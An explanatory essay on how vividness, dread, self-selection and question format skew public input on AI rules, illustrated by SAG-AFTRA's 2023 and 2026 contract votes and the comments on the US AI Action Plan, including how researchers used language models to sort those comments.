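# Salience and fear in public input on AI rules

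## How vividness and fear shape what people tell rule-makers

Public input on AI rules is what people tell governments, unions and companies that ask them how to govern artificial intelligence. It includes votes, written comments, survey answers and the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. Often most of it concerns a single subject. In early 2025, the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan, a program of federal AI policy. About 95 percent of the submissions from individuals concerned copyright, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Other requests have drawn answers about digital copies of actors, about data centers, or about human extinction.

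According to a familiar explanation from the psychology of risk, people overrate vivid threats and then ask for rules against them. A vivid threat is concrete, emotional and easy to picture, such as a studio putting an actor's scanned face into a film the actor never made. Vividness gives a threat much of its salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and holds attention. Fifty years of experiments support parts of this explanation. Another explanation, which requires no errors of judgment, is that a docket (the public file of comments on a government proposal or question) can fill up with one concern simply because the people who hold that concern are the ones who write in.

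### The availability heuristic

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because frequent things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

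In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex (such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor) and 20 of less famous people of the other (such as Lana Turner or William Fulbright). Listeners asked to write down the names they remembered recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the other 20. Another 99 listeners were asked only whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names. In another study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people thought the first position was more common for most of them, presumably because it is easier to search memory for words that begin with K. Paying people for accuracy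 did not help.

All of this concerns things people can count. Tversky and Kahneman extended the idea to one-off events, where people imagine scenarios instead of recalling cases, but they argued for this extension without testing it in experiments. Several of the threats that dominate public input on AI are one-off events.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. People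 overestimated deaths from botulism, floods, tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, tuberculosis, stroke and asthma, which the researchers called "quiet killers".

The researchers also went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It reported deaths by homicide 9.6 times as often as deaths by suicide, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. People tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that the newspaper covered heavily, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.59.

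The data support a link between press coverage and these errors, but they don't show that the coverage causes them. The measure that best matched people's estimates was whether a separate group of students personally knew anyone who had died of the cause, and later research has found only limited support for the idea that mistakes about risk mirror the news. Participants also had a rough sense of scale, although some of their estimates were badly wrong. When Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people to estimate the number of deaths directly, the average estimates rose and fell with the true figures (a correlation of about 0.9), over a range in which the most common cause was more than a million times as frequent as the rarest.

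Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 new students that ease of imagining, personal memories and media publicity had misled earlier participants, and instructed them to resist these influences. The warned students did no better than students who had no warning. A consultation notice that asks commenters not to be swayed by headlines would probably have as little effect.

### Dread and probability neglect

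Availability explains mistakes about frequency, but dread can make a risk seem large even to people who judge its frequency fairly well. Paul Slovic, one of the researchers on the causes-of-death study, reviewed a decade of work on dread in *Science* in 1987. In one study he described, several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. League of Women Voters members and students ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The lay rankings did not, even though laypeople could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked and knew roughly how many people nuclear power killed.

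Slovic used the term "dread" for the qualities that set such hazards apart. People felt that the hazard was beyond their control, could kill many at once, and endangered people who had not chosen the risk or did not share the benefits. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Dread therefore raises concern independently of expected deaths, so correcting someone's figures may not change what they ask a regulator to do. This does not settle whether such fear is irrational.

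Fear of an outcome can also make people less sensitive to how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock in an experiment. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent, so a 99-fold increase in the risk raised the price only 1.43-fold. For other participants, the bad outcome was losing $20, and the price rose 18-fold. That was still well below the 99-fold rise in the expected loss, from 20 cents to $19.80, but these participants were clearly taking the odds into account.

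The same pattern held for pleasant outcomes. When a prize was certain, people preferred one with little emotional charge to one with a lot. When the chance of winning was small, they preferred the emotional prize, as one would expect if excitement about it barely fell as the odds of winning did.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) applied the idea to law and to American reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the apple pesticide Alar and the anthrax scare of 2001. He concluded that institutions need some protection against policies built on ungrounded fears, but also that a government can exploit the effect to draw attention to risks that deserve more concern than they get. His evidence included experiments on shocks and arsenic. In one arsenic experiment that vividly described the resulting cancer, people offered about the same sum to remove the risk from their drinking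 water even when the risk differed tenfold.

"Neglect" somewhat overstates the general finding. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants did respond to probability, since their prices rose from seven dollars to ten, and the shocks they were pricing were hypothetical. In *A shocking experiment*, people faced lotteries over real, painful shocks. They distorted the probabilities rather than ignoring them, typically giving small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Physical reactions may track probability less closely than choices do. In laboratory measurements, people's heart rates as they waited for a shock were the same whether the chance of it was 50 or 100 percent.

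Probability neglect is very hard to detect in public comments. A person who neglects the odds of a harm would ask for the same rule whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. A person who weighed the odds and found the harm bad enough to forbid in either case would do the same. Commenters seldom state a probability, so these two people can write identical letters.

### Availability cascades

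In 1999 Timur Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein described how people can reinforce one another's judgments of this kind, a process they called an availability cascade. Someone describes a threat memorably, and others repeat it. Each repetition makes the threat easier to recall and therefore more plausible to the next listener, who repeats it in turn. As the concern spreads, people who doubt it also learn that saying so makes them look callous or ignorant, so they stay quiet, and evidence that might have slowed the cascade is left out of public discussion. Activists, companies and politicians who understand the process, whom Kuran and Sunstein called availability entrepreneurs, can deliberately start or steer it.

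In the 1970s, scientists started the debate over recombinant DNA by calling for restraint in splicing genes between organisms, and the public praised them for it. Then speculation took over, and the scarier a scenario was, the more publicity it got. In much of the later discussion, people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and critics ended up vilifying the scientists who had urged caution.

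A decade earlier, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) had also asked, in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, why risks that technical experts rate as minor so often stir strong public concern and cost so much. In their framework, social processes such as talk can make a risk seem smaller to the public as well as larger. It is therefore as important to explain why some threats are missing from a docket as why one dominates it.

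Cascades have less evidence behind them than the rest of this psychology. Experimenters can give one group a 1 percent chance of a shock and another group a 99 percent chance, but nobody can rerun the Alar scare without the television coverage. The evidence is mostly case histories, and someone who picks out scares in hindsight will tend to find cascades in them. Still, people who count comments can safely take one warning from the idea, that ten thousand commenters who have all been listening to each other may supply far fewer than ten thousand independent judgments.

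### Four sources of a lopsided result

The effects described above come from individual judgment. People misjudge a threat, or weigh it by something other than its expected harm, and their answers reflect this. Self-selection, mobilization and the format of the question can also skew public input.

People decide for themselves whether to take part (self-selection), so those whom a threat affects or alarms most turn up in the greatest numbers. This alone can make a concern held by a small minority dominate a docket. Suppose 5 percent of a million people hold some concern, and 2 percent of those 50,000 people each submit a comment about it. They send 1,000 comments. If only 0.01 percent of the other 950,000 people comment, on any subject, they add 95. The concern then accounts for 91 percent of the 1,095 comments.

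Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Those who hold A may know precisely how likely the harm is and how much it would cost them. The general formula is

share of docket = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the fraction of the population with concern A, *a* is the rate at which they comment and *b* is the rate for everyone else. What counts is the ratio of *a* to *b*. In the example it is 200 to 1, which sounds extreme, but both rates are tiny and a tiny rate is easy to multiply. The White House (2025) received just over 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan, or about one for every 34,000 residents of the United States.

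With 5 percent of people holding concern A and everyone else commenting at 0.01 percent, the docket changes as follows:

| Comment rate among people with concern A | Ratio to everyone else's rate | Share of the docket about A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 34% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 72% |
| 2% | 200 | 91% |
| 4% | 400 | 95% |

A docket's proportions put almost no limit on how many people share a concern unless rule-makers have some idea how likely people with and without the concern are to comment. The docket does not supply those two rates. One that is 91 percent about A would also result if half the population held the concern and were about ten and a half times as likely as the rest to comment.

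In mobilization, a union, trade group or campaign urges its supporters to take part and often gives them a prepared text. This produces template responses, which people have copied or lightly adapted. In the table, a campaign that doubles the comment rate among people with concern A moves the docket from the fourth row to the fifth. A form letter is also weaker evidence of how much someone cares than a page written unprompted, because adding a name to it shows agreement but may take only a minute. That agreement is still information, and form letters may help people who lack the time or confidence to write to a government themselves.

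The format of a question can skew answers even when everybody takes part. An open question lets people name whatever they like, which directly favors salient concerns, the ones already on their minds. A closed question offers a list, and respondents will mark as serious some concerns they would never have raised themselves, but they can't mark one that isn't listed. A bundled vote, a single yes or no on a package of many provisions, doesn't show which provision decided the result. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, whom they sample and when they ask.

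Dreksler and colleagues draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI from 218 studies. The great majority of its public-opinion questions ask what people think, and few ask what they feel or do. This limits what the database can show about fear because, as they point out, what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into how they act. Writing a comment is an act, so a poll of beliefs and a docket of comments can give different pictures of the same population without either being wrong.

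Researchers can roughly tell the four sources apart because they leave different traces. Self-selection and mobilization should largely disappear when researchers draw a random sample and most of the people they approach agree to answer. Copied text is evidence of mobilization, although a campaign that persuades people to write in their own words leaves much less evidence. If the leading concern changes when pollsters reword the question or replace a list with a blank box, the way they asked partly explains the result. Errors of judgment are harder to detect because they remain even with random sampling and careful wording, and identifying them requires knowing the right answer.

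### Skewed compared with what

Public input is skewed when it departs from some baseline, and arguments about skew often go wrong because each side has a different baseline in mind. Three baselines deserve serious consideration.

The easiest benchmark to apply is what the whole population cares about now, which a good random-sample poll can estimate. If nine-tenths of a docket is about concern A but only one person in twenty holds that concern, the docket is skewed by this standard. But the poll also reflects any cascade under way when it is taken. If half the country has just watched the same alarming documentary, the docket and the poll may agree perfectly and both reflect the documentary.

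Another possible benchmark is what the population would care about after learning more. Two methods are used to estimate this. In a civic assembly (or citizens' assembly), a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population studies an issue and writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample before and after balanced briefing, discussion and questions to experts. This benchmark reduces the influence of ignorance and the day's headlines, but it depends on the people who write the briefing. If an assembly hears two speakers on jobs and none on privacy, its members may give jobs more weight.

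The last is expected harm, the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Lichtenstein and her colleagues could tell that their participants were wrong because the National Center for Health Statistics had counted the deaths. Nobody has such counts for most of the harms people fear from AI, and experts' estimates for the largest of them differ widely. Expected harm also leaves out much that people may reasonably want from a rule, such as a say in how their own face is used, or some fairness in who carries the risk.

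The same docket can be badly skewed by one benchmark and fairly accurate by another. Illustrators who flood a consultation with comments on copyright misrepresent what the average citizen worries about, but they may be right that the harm to illustrators is near and large. Choosing a benchmark is partly choosing who should decide. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, argued for expected harm, because people make many mistakes about risk and sensible law will follow the statistics rather than ordinary opinion. Rose (2026), a technology-policy fellow at Georgetown University who used to work at Meta, proposes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the public set the values and priorities and experts choose the technical means. Public anxiety would then help guide what experts work on. The proposal is attractive, but it assumes that whoever gathers the priorities can distinguish the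 public's from those of the people who took part.

### How input reaches the rules

The damage a lopsided result can do depends on how the rule-maker uses it. Polls have no formal force, but legislators, companies and campaigners read them to judge what voters will support or punish. A poll therefore influences them mainly through its headline number, which is the part most sensitive to wording. Assemblies produce recommendations that a council or legislature may adopt, amend or shelve. Rose lists a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, and a set of panels in Utah among the current American efforts on AI. He concedes that institutions treated many earlier efforts as "nice to have" and kept them away from the real decisions.

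People misread dockets more often than any other channel, because large numbers of comments look like votes. When an American agency proposes a binding rule, it must respond to each significant point, however few commenters raise it. A thousand copies of one argument need only one answer, and a single engineer who spots a flaw in the draft can matter more than all of them. The AI Action Plan request carried even less obligation, since it asked for information and proposed no rule. The White House said it had sought input on policy priorities from "interested public parties", which implies that respondents selected themselves. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that ran the request jointly with the White House science office, published 10,068 responses with a notice that they do not represent the government's views. Staff can learn a good deal from the arguments and evidence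 in such a file, but a tally mostly shows who heard about the request and cared enough to reply.

When union members ratify a contract by majority vote, its AI terms bind the employers who signed it, whatever mix of fear, calculation and fatigue led members to approve it. Everyone entitled to vote is on a known list, so one can work out how many did not vote. But members cast a single ballot on the whole agreement, including pay, pensions and AI protections, so a yes vote does not show which terms they supported.

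## The actors' union votes on AI terms in 2023 and 2026

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors, stunt performers, broadcasters and other media workers, has about 160,000 members. Every few years it negotiates a film and television contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. The contract works much like a regulation, because studios have to meet its minimum terms for every performer it covers, and the union can take a studio that breaks them to an arbitrator. Those terms have included rules on AI since 2023.

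Unlike legislatures, unions need employers to agree to their AI rules. Federal labor law also doesn't require employers to bargain over anything except wages, hours and working conditions, as SAG-AFTRA explained to members in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*. While picketing, some members had called for a complete ban on AI. The union answered that it had aimed for limits instead, partly because it couldn't control companies it had no contract with.

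### What the 2023 contract offered

Most of the AI terms concerned digital replicas, which are copies of a real performer's voice or likeness that a producer can put into scenes the performer never acted. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, summarized the terms in its *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). A producer who wanted to scan an actor had to give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's consent, signed or initialed separately from the rest of the employment contract. The producer also needed consent to use the replica, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. If the producer used the replica in place of the actor, the actor earned a day's pay for each day the same scenes would have taken in person.

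The terms had exceptions. Producers didn't need consent for a use that left the scene substantially as performed or scripted, and actors paid above a set threshold got no extra money when a replica stood in for them.

Protection was weaker against synthetic performers, which are computer-generated characters that look human but don't resemble any identifiable person. A producer who gave such a character a human role had to notify the union and bargain over what to pay, if anything. The studios agreed only to regular meetings about possible payment for the use of past performances to train AI systems.

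The same ballot covered many terms besides those on AI. Minimum pay would rise by 7 percent at once, 4 percent in July 2024 and 3.5 percent in July 2025, or about 15 percent in total. If a fifth of a streaming service's domestic subscribers watched a show within 90 days, its cast would share a bonus, and a further payment would go into a fund for streaming performers. The package also included rules on taped auditions, hair and makeup, and intimate scenes. SAG-AFTRA (2023) valued the whole package at $1.014 billion.

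### The vote and the objections

Members ratified the contract on December 5, 2023, by 78.33 to 21.67 percent on a turnout of 38.15 percent, according to the union's president and its chief negotiator (Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland, 2023). The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* reported that this was the union's highest turnout for a contract vote.

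Dalton (2023), in the Associated Press article *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*, reported that AI had been the most hard-fought issue in the talks and "the main driver of dissent" during the voting. That is a reporter's judgment of a public argument, and those who argued publicly were a small part of the roughly 12,000 members who voted no. The vote was open to 145,000 members, only about 60,000 of whom worked under the contract.

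Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board, objected to the way actors would give consent. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) that consent at the time of hiring was "coercion", because a studio could refuse to hire anyone who wouldn't agree to a scan. In its answers to members, the union agreed that producers could make scanning a condition of employment and said they had already been doing so, but that actors would now know in advance. Sharma's objection is about who has the power to refuse, and a person could make it without overrating a vivid danger.

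Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, was more concerned about synthetic performers. She said in an interview reported in TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions* that members should approve the deal only "if they don't want to work anymore". She was right that the contract let studios use synthetic performers after notice and bargaining. The union replied that without the clause, studios could have used them without telling anyone. Neither side could show how many jobs would disappear, and Bateman treated the worst outcome as the expected one.

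Matthew Modine, another board member, had run against Drescher for the presidency in 2021. In a statement published by Showbiz411, he predicted that the contract would split actors into those successful enough to refuse a scan, those who needed work too badly to refuse, and those who refused and lost jobs. He wrote that studios would eventually replace all of them with performers "digitally cobbled together from dead actors". He also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that people usually get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally new.

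Like Sharma, Modine made a serious argument about actors who can't afford to refuse. But his vivid claim that a studio could regenerate a scanned actor "whenever and however" it chose, forever, went beyond the contract, which tied consent to a described use and generally required new consent for another film.

AI was rarely the only complaint, even among prominent opponents. Sharma and a fellow board member, Anne-Marie Johnson, called AI key to their opposition but had other reservations, according to RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Board Members Explain ‘No’ Votes* (2023). The voice actor Brock Powell told the Los Angeles Times that the union had also gained too little on residuals (payments for reuse of a performer's work) and on access to streaming data.

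Worry about AI also led some actors to vote for the contract. A film crew had scanned Jessica Brown, a background actor, for a Marvel production during the pandemic, and she found it "a little frightening". After that experience, she voted yes because of the contract's protections for background actors.

### Would 99 percent have approved the deal without AI?

After the count, Crabtree-Ireland told the Associated Press that members were happy with the financial gains and that, setting AI aside, 99 percent would "probably" have ratified. He had negotiated the deal, so he was also praising the rest of it. For the no vote to fall from 21.67 percent to 1 percent, AI would have had to be the deciding issue for more than 95 percent of those who voted no.

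Nobody appears to have published a survey of why members voted as they did. The best available comparison is with the union's earlier votes on the same contract, before it contained AI terms. Members approved it by 92 percent in 2014, 76 percent in 2017 and 74 percent in 2020, so the 2023 result was the second-highest approval since the union formed in a 2012 merger. In 2009 one of its predecessors, the Screen Actors Guild, ratified a film and television contract by 78 to 22 percent on a turnout of about 35 percent, Adweek reported. That result was almost exactly the same as the one in 2023, although the 2009 contract did not cover digital replicas.

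Nicole Cyrille, a nonvoting member of the 2023 negotiating committee, gave an account quite different from Crabtree-Ireland's. She told The New Republic, citing internal union data, that the share of no votes was comparable to that for earlier contracts, and she attributed the impression of mass opposition to "the loudness of social media". She too was defending the deal, but the published results support her.

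Past votes are an imperfect guide to how members would have voted in 2023 if AI had not come up. The 2023 package was worth over $1 billion, against $318 million for the 2020 one, so members might have been unusually pleased with it. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Film and TV Contract* (Robb, 2020) reports that the 2020 vote was widely seen as a referendum on the union's leaders, which may have raised the no vote that year. If the 92 percent approval in 2014 is the right comparison, AI could have lowered approval of the 2023 deal by as much as 14 points. If 2017 or 2020 is the right comparison, AI may not have lowered it at all. None of these votes makes it likely that 99 percent would have approved the deal without the AI issue.

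In October 2023, 99 percent of voting members of the Writers Guild of America ratified the contract that ended their own strike. The vote was 8,435 to 90, according to WGA (2023). Their deal also had AI terms, which The New Republic judged much stronger than the actors' because companies could not require writers to use AI or treat it as a writer. But SAG-AFTRA is over 13 times as large as the WGA and covers many more kinds of work, so its members have more to disagree about. The directors, who had not gone on strike, approved their 2023 contract by 87 percent, according to their guild, DGA (2023).

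Other SAG-AFTRA votes suggest that AI terms do not provoke dissent simply by being on the ballot. In March 2024, members approved television animation contracts by 95.52 percent, up from 87.68 percent for the previous contracts in 2020. SAG-AFTRA (2024) described the new agreement as its first for animation voice work with AI protections. In May 2025, members approved commercials contracts with AI consent and pay terms by 96.90 percent, SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported. Voice actors had at least as much reason as screen actors to be afraid, since Modine had said they were already losing work to AI. However, the union gave no turnout for these votes, and they did not follow a four-month strike or a public campaign like the one against the 2023 deal.

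### The 2026 contract

By the next round of talks, in early 2026, the threat had a well-known example in Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress that had made synthetic performers a heated subject in Hollywood the year before. Observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would require producers who used a synthetic performer to pay what a human would have earned into a fund. Studio sources said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that this was a nonstarter, because the studios still regarded their use of synthetic performers as hypothetical.

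The two sides settled on a different rule. The studios declared that they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer adds such value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. If they can't agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argued that this uncertainty would deter studios, but it could also leave actors unsure how much protection they have.

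This contract was also a package, which included larger payments into the streaming fund, a path to merging the union's two pension plans and, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), raises of 3 percent a year. Members approved it by 91.42 to 8.58 percent, with a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

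Because turnout changed so much, votes are easier to compare as a share of all eligible members. In 2023, for example, 21.67 percent of the votes, at 38.15 percent turnout, came from 8.3 percent of eligible members. The 2017 figures come from Backstage's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Studio Contract Through 2020* and the 2020 figures from SAG-AFTRA.

| Year | Yes share of votes | Turnout | Yes votes, share of eligible members | No votes, share of eligible members |
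|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 75.79% | 15.33% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 74.22% | 27.15% | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% | 29.9% | 8.3% |
| 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | 17.6% | 1.7% |

Turnout rose by 11 points between 2020 and 2023, and nearly nine-tenths of the increase went to the yes side. Any extra opponents brought out by the argument over AI were far fewer than the extra supporters.

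Between 2023 and 2026, yes votes fell by 41 percent and no votes by 80 percent. Lower turnout alone can't explain the difference, because approval would have stayed at 78 percent if both sides' votes had fallen at the same rate. Low-turnout votes don't always produce high approval either. In 2017 even fewer members voted, and about a quarter of them voted no.

The absence of a strike in 2026 is a better but incomplete explanation. Members who had gone 118 days without film and television work in 2023 had reason to expect a lot in return. Kate Bond, a strike captain, told The New Republic that they had given their leaders "all the leverage they needed". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, the 2026 negotiations were "drama-free" and most people expected approval. A mildly unhappy member therefore had little reason to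 vote. Yet the 2017 and 2020 contracts didn't follow actors' strikes either, and both drew far more opposition than the 2026 contract.

Better terms probably account for some of the change. The new rule dealt directly with synthetic performers, Bateman's main complaint in 2023. The pension merger would also have won votes, since members had long complained that splitting their contributions between two plans could leave them without benefits, as the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Familiarity may have helped too, because by 2026 actors had worked under the consent rules for over two years, and large majorities had already accepted AI terms in the animation and commercials votes. Without a survey, nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

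Opposition fell sharply between the 2023 and 2026 votes, even though Tilly Norwood had made replacement by a machine much easier to picture. If vivid threats drove members to vote no, opposition should have risen. Members may still have been afraid, and Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that many feared for their jobs. Fear can lead actors to vote yes if they think the rule will protect them, as Brown did in 2023, or no if they think it is too weak.

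### How one provision can decide a bundled vote

A member voting on a whole contract has to add up what its parts are worth and compare the total with what would follow from rejecting it. Roughly, the member votes yes when

value of pay terms + value of AI terms + value of everything else > value of rejecting the deal

Suppose two actors both score the AI terms at −5 and rejecting the contract at 0. One scores the rest of the contract at +7 and votes yes. The other scores it at +4 and votes no. They vote differently even though they agree about the AI terms. Those terms decided the second actor's vote, because that actor would have approved the contract without them.

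Some opponents in 2023 welcomed the contract's other gains but considered them essentially useless if studios could replace human actors, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members*. On this view, the value of a raise depends on how much work an actor still gets. The raises in the 2023 contract came to about 15 percent, so an actor would lose their entire benefit if AI reduced the actor's paid days by a little over 13 percent.

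An actor could sensibly vote no despite liking nearly everything else in the deal if they had good reason to expect a loss of that size and thought rejecting the deal would prevent it. Probability neglect could also lead to the same vote.

Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after a no vote. SAG-AFTRA warned that the studios might withdraw some or all of their concessions, and that new talks probably wouldn't begin immediately. Until then the 2020 terms, which had no AI protections, would mostly apply. Modine believed that the union could resume negotiations on AI without losing what it had gained. Two members with the same fears could therefore vote differently. The 78 percent who approved the deal include an unknown number who disliked its AI terms but doubted that another month on strike would improve them.

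British actors voted separately on AI in December 2025, when negotiations between their union, Equity, and Pact, the trade body for British producers, had stalled. Equity asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. About 7,700 actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked under its agreement with Pact were eligible to vote, Screen Daily reported. Turnout was 75 percent, and 99.6 percent voted yes, Tabahriti reported for Reuters.

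The question didn't include pay rises or pensions, so they can't have confused that result. Most of the eligible performers were willing to say they would refuse scans, though the result covers only that narrow matter. The ballot was also not legally binding, and members could support it without giving up a raise or voting to strike, so it doesn't show how much money or work they would trade for stronger AI terms. The American actors did have to make that trade.

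## Comments on the US AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On February 6 his Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which "priority actions" the plan should include. NITRD, the computing office that ran the request with OSTP, said the goals were to sustain "America's AI dominance" and to keep needlessly burdensome requirements from holding back private companies. The request went to a far larger group than the actors' union vote and asked a much more open question, whereas the union had a list of everyone who could vote and offered them two answers.

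The request for comments on the US AI Action Plan was open-ended, and people could name any priority. But the president had already settled the plan's purpose, and the request sought ideas on how AI companies could get ahead. People who wanted those companies to slow down, or to pay artists, were responding to that same request.

The comment period ended on March 15. Later that month the law firm Mintz (2025) reported that OSTP had received 8,755 comments, and in late April the government published 10,068. In its announcement, the White House gave chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research as examples of topics in the comments, but did not mention copyright.

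### Nearly nine-tenths of the docket

Individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, or 93 percent, according to a count by the Institute for Progress (IFP). About 40 percent of these individuals gave an obvious pseudonym or no name. By comparison, *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of three countries, found that individuals made up 36 percent of respondents to an Australian consultation on AI. It attributed the differences between the countries partly to how each government had publicized its request.

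Around 95 percent of the American individuals' submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many were about the effects on artists. Copyright's share of the whole docket follows from these figures:

0.95 × 9,313 ≈ 8,847 submissions

8,847 / 10,068 ≈ 88 percent

That share is a minimum, because it assumes that none of the other 755 submissions dealt with copyright, and some did. If all of them had, it would be 95 percent.

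IFP also judged that over 90 percent of the individual comments were extremely short, negative and without substance. For policy ideas, it used 721 submissions from organizations, from which it extracted 4,784 recommendations, an average of 6.6 each. It sorted the recommendations into 20 topics, and a recommendation could fall under more than one. It published counts for eight of the topics.

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
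|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

The three most common topics were infrastructure, "standards & regulation", and "Data & IP", which would include copyright. Organizations therefore cared about copyright too, but their requests covered a much wider range of topics.

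Part of the contrast arises because IFP changed what it was counting. The second tally counts a trade association with ten requests ten times and an individual with one request not at all. Yet some individuals made detailed proposals. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Szymczak (2025), an illustrator with a small design business, asked for creators' consent before AI companies use their work, a licensing market, disclosure of training data and labels on AI-generated content. If just under 10 percent of the individual comments were neither short nor empty, there were up to 930 such comments, more than the 721 from organizations.

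Calling a comment "non-substantive" is also a judgment about how useful it is to someone drafting policy. A one-line comment asking the government not to let companies train on artists' work without permission is clear, even though it adds little to what officials already know.

### How software sorted the comments

IFP used AI to pull recommendations out of the submissions, group similar ones and tag each with its topics. Such software can miss a recommendation or put it in the wrong group. It can also easily misidentify who is writing, because two-fifths of the individuals are anonymous and others, like Szymczak, run a business. The topic labels are the broadest source of doubt, because a comment that complains about stolen art, lost jobs and power consumption relates equally to copyright, employment and energy.

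IFP gave no error rate. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, read the same docket and concluded that "nearly all" of the more than 9,000 individuals had raised copyright. This supports IFP's figure, although IAPP did not explain how it had counted. Even if the true share among individuals were 85 percent instead of 95, copyright would still account for at least 79 percent of the docket.

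*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), used a language model to sort the comments. Following written instructions, the model identified the type of submitter and chose up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate", for each comment. In a comparison before the full run, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of institution and about 85 percent of the time on worldview. The researchers then refined the instructions, used the cheaper model for all 10,068 comments and corrected some mistakes by hand. In one case the model had treated a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion as the company's.

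Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with careful human readers, since both models can make the same mistake. The instructions given to the model matter at least as much. Carvão and his colleagues told the model to discard comments that were unserious, off-topic or too vague, and it removed 485. One was "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", which is a brief policy request.

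An earlier project, *The need for trust* by the AI company Imbue, relied more on human readers. Imbue's staff and paid crowd workers answered questions about a sample of comments, and Imbue compared their answers with a language model's. Yes-or-no questions gave more reliable results than asking the model to list people's concerns, but Imbue still had to rewrite some of the questions. One had combined loss of privacy with misuse of data, and the answers became more reliable after Imbue limited it to privacy.

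Carvão and his colleagues called the docket "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but even perfectly accurate sorting can't correct for self-selection.

### Copyright and making a living

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same comments in a way that seems at first to conflict with IFP's description. The researchers measured how often terms appeared and used topic modeling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together into topics. They then compared comments from individuals, academics, companies and other groups with one another and with the finished plan. Individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's impact on life, while the other groups were more concerned with how AI is developed.

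The two descriptions are probably compatible. Szymczak's letter objects to new exceptions in copyright law, so IFP's method would put it under copyright. But he begins with the business that supported his family "until recently", and much of the rest is about clients, income and people's reasons for making things. A method that groups words could easily place the letter under work or daily life. Carvão and his colleagues had a third label for letters like his, "Public Interest AI", which they told their model to prefer when a comment focused on rights, consent or creative access.

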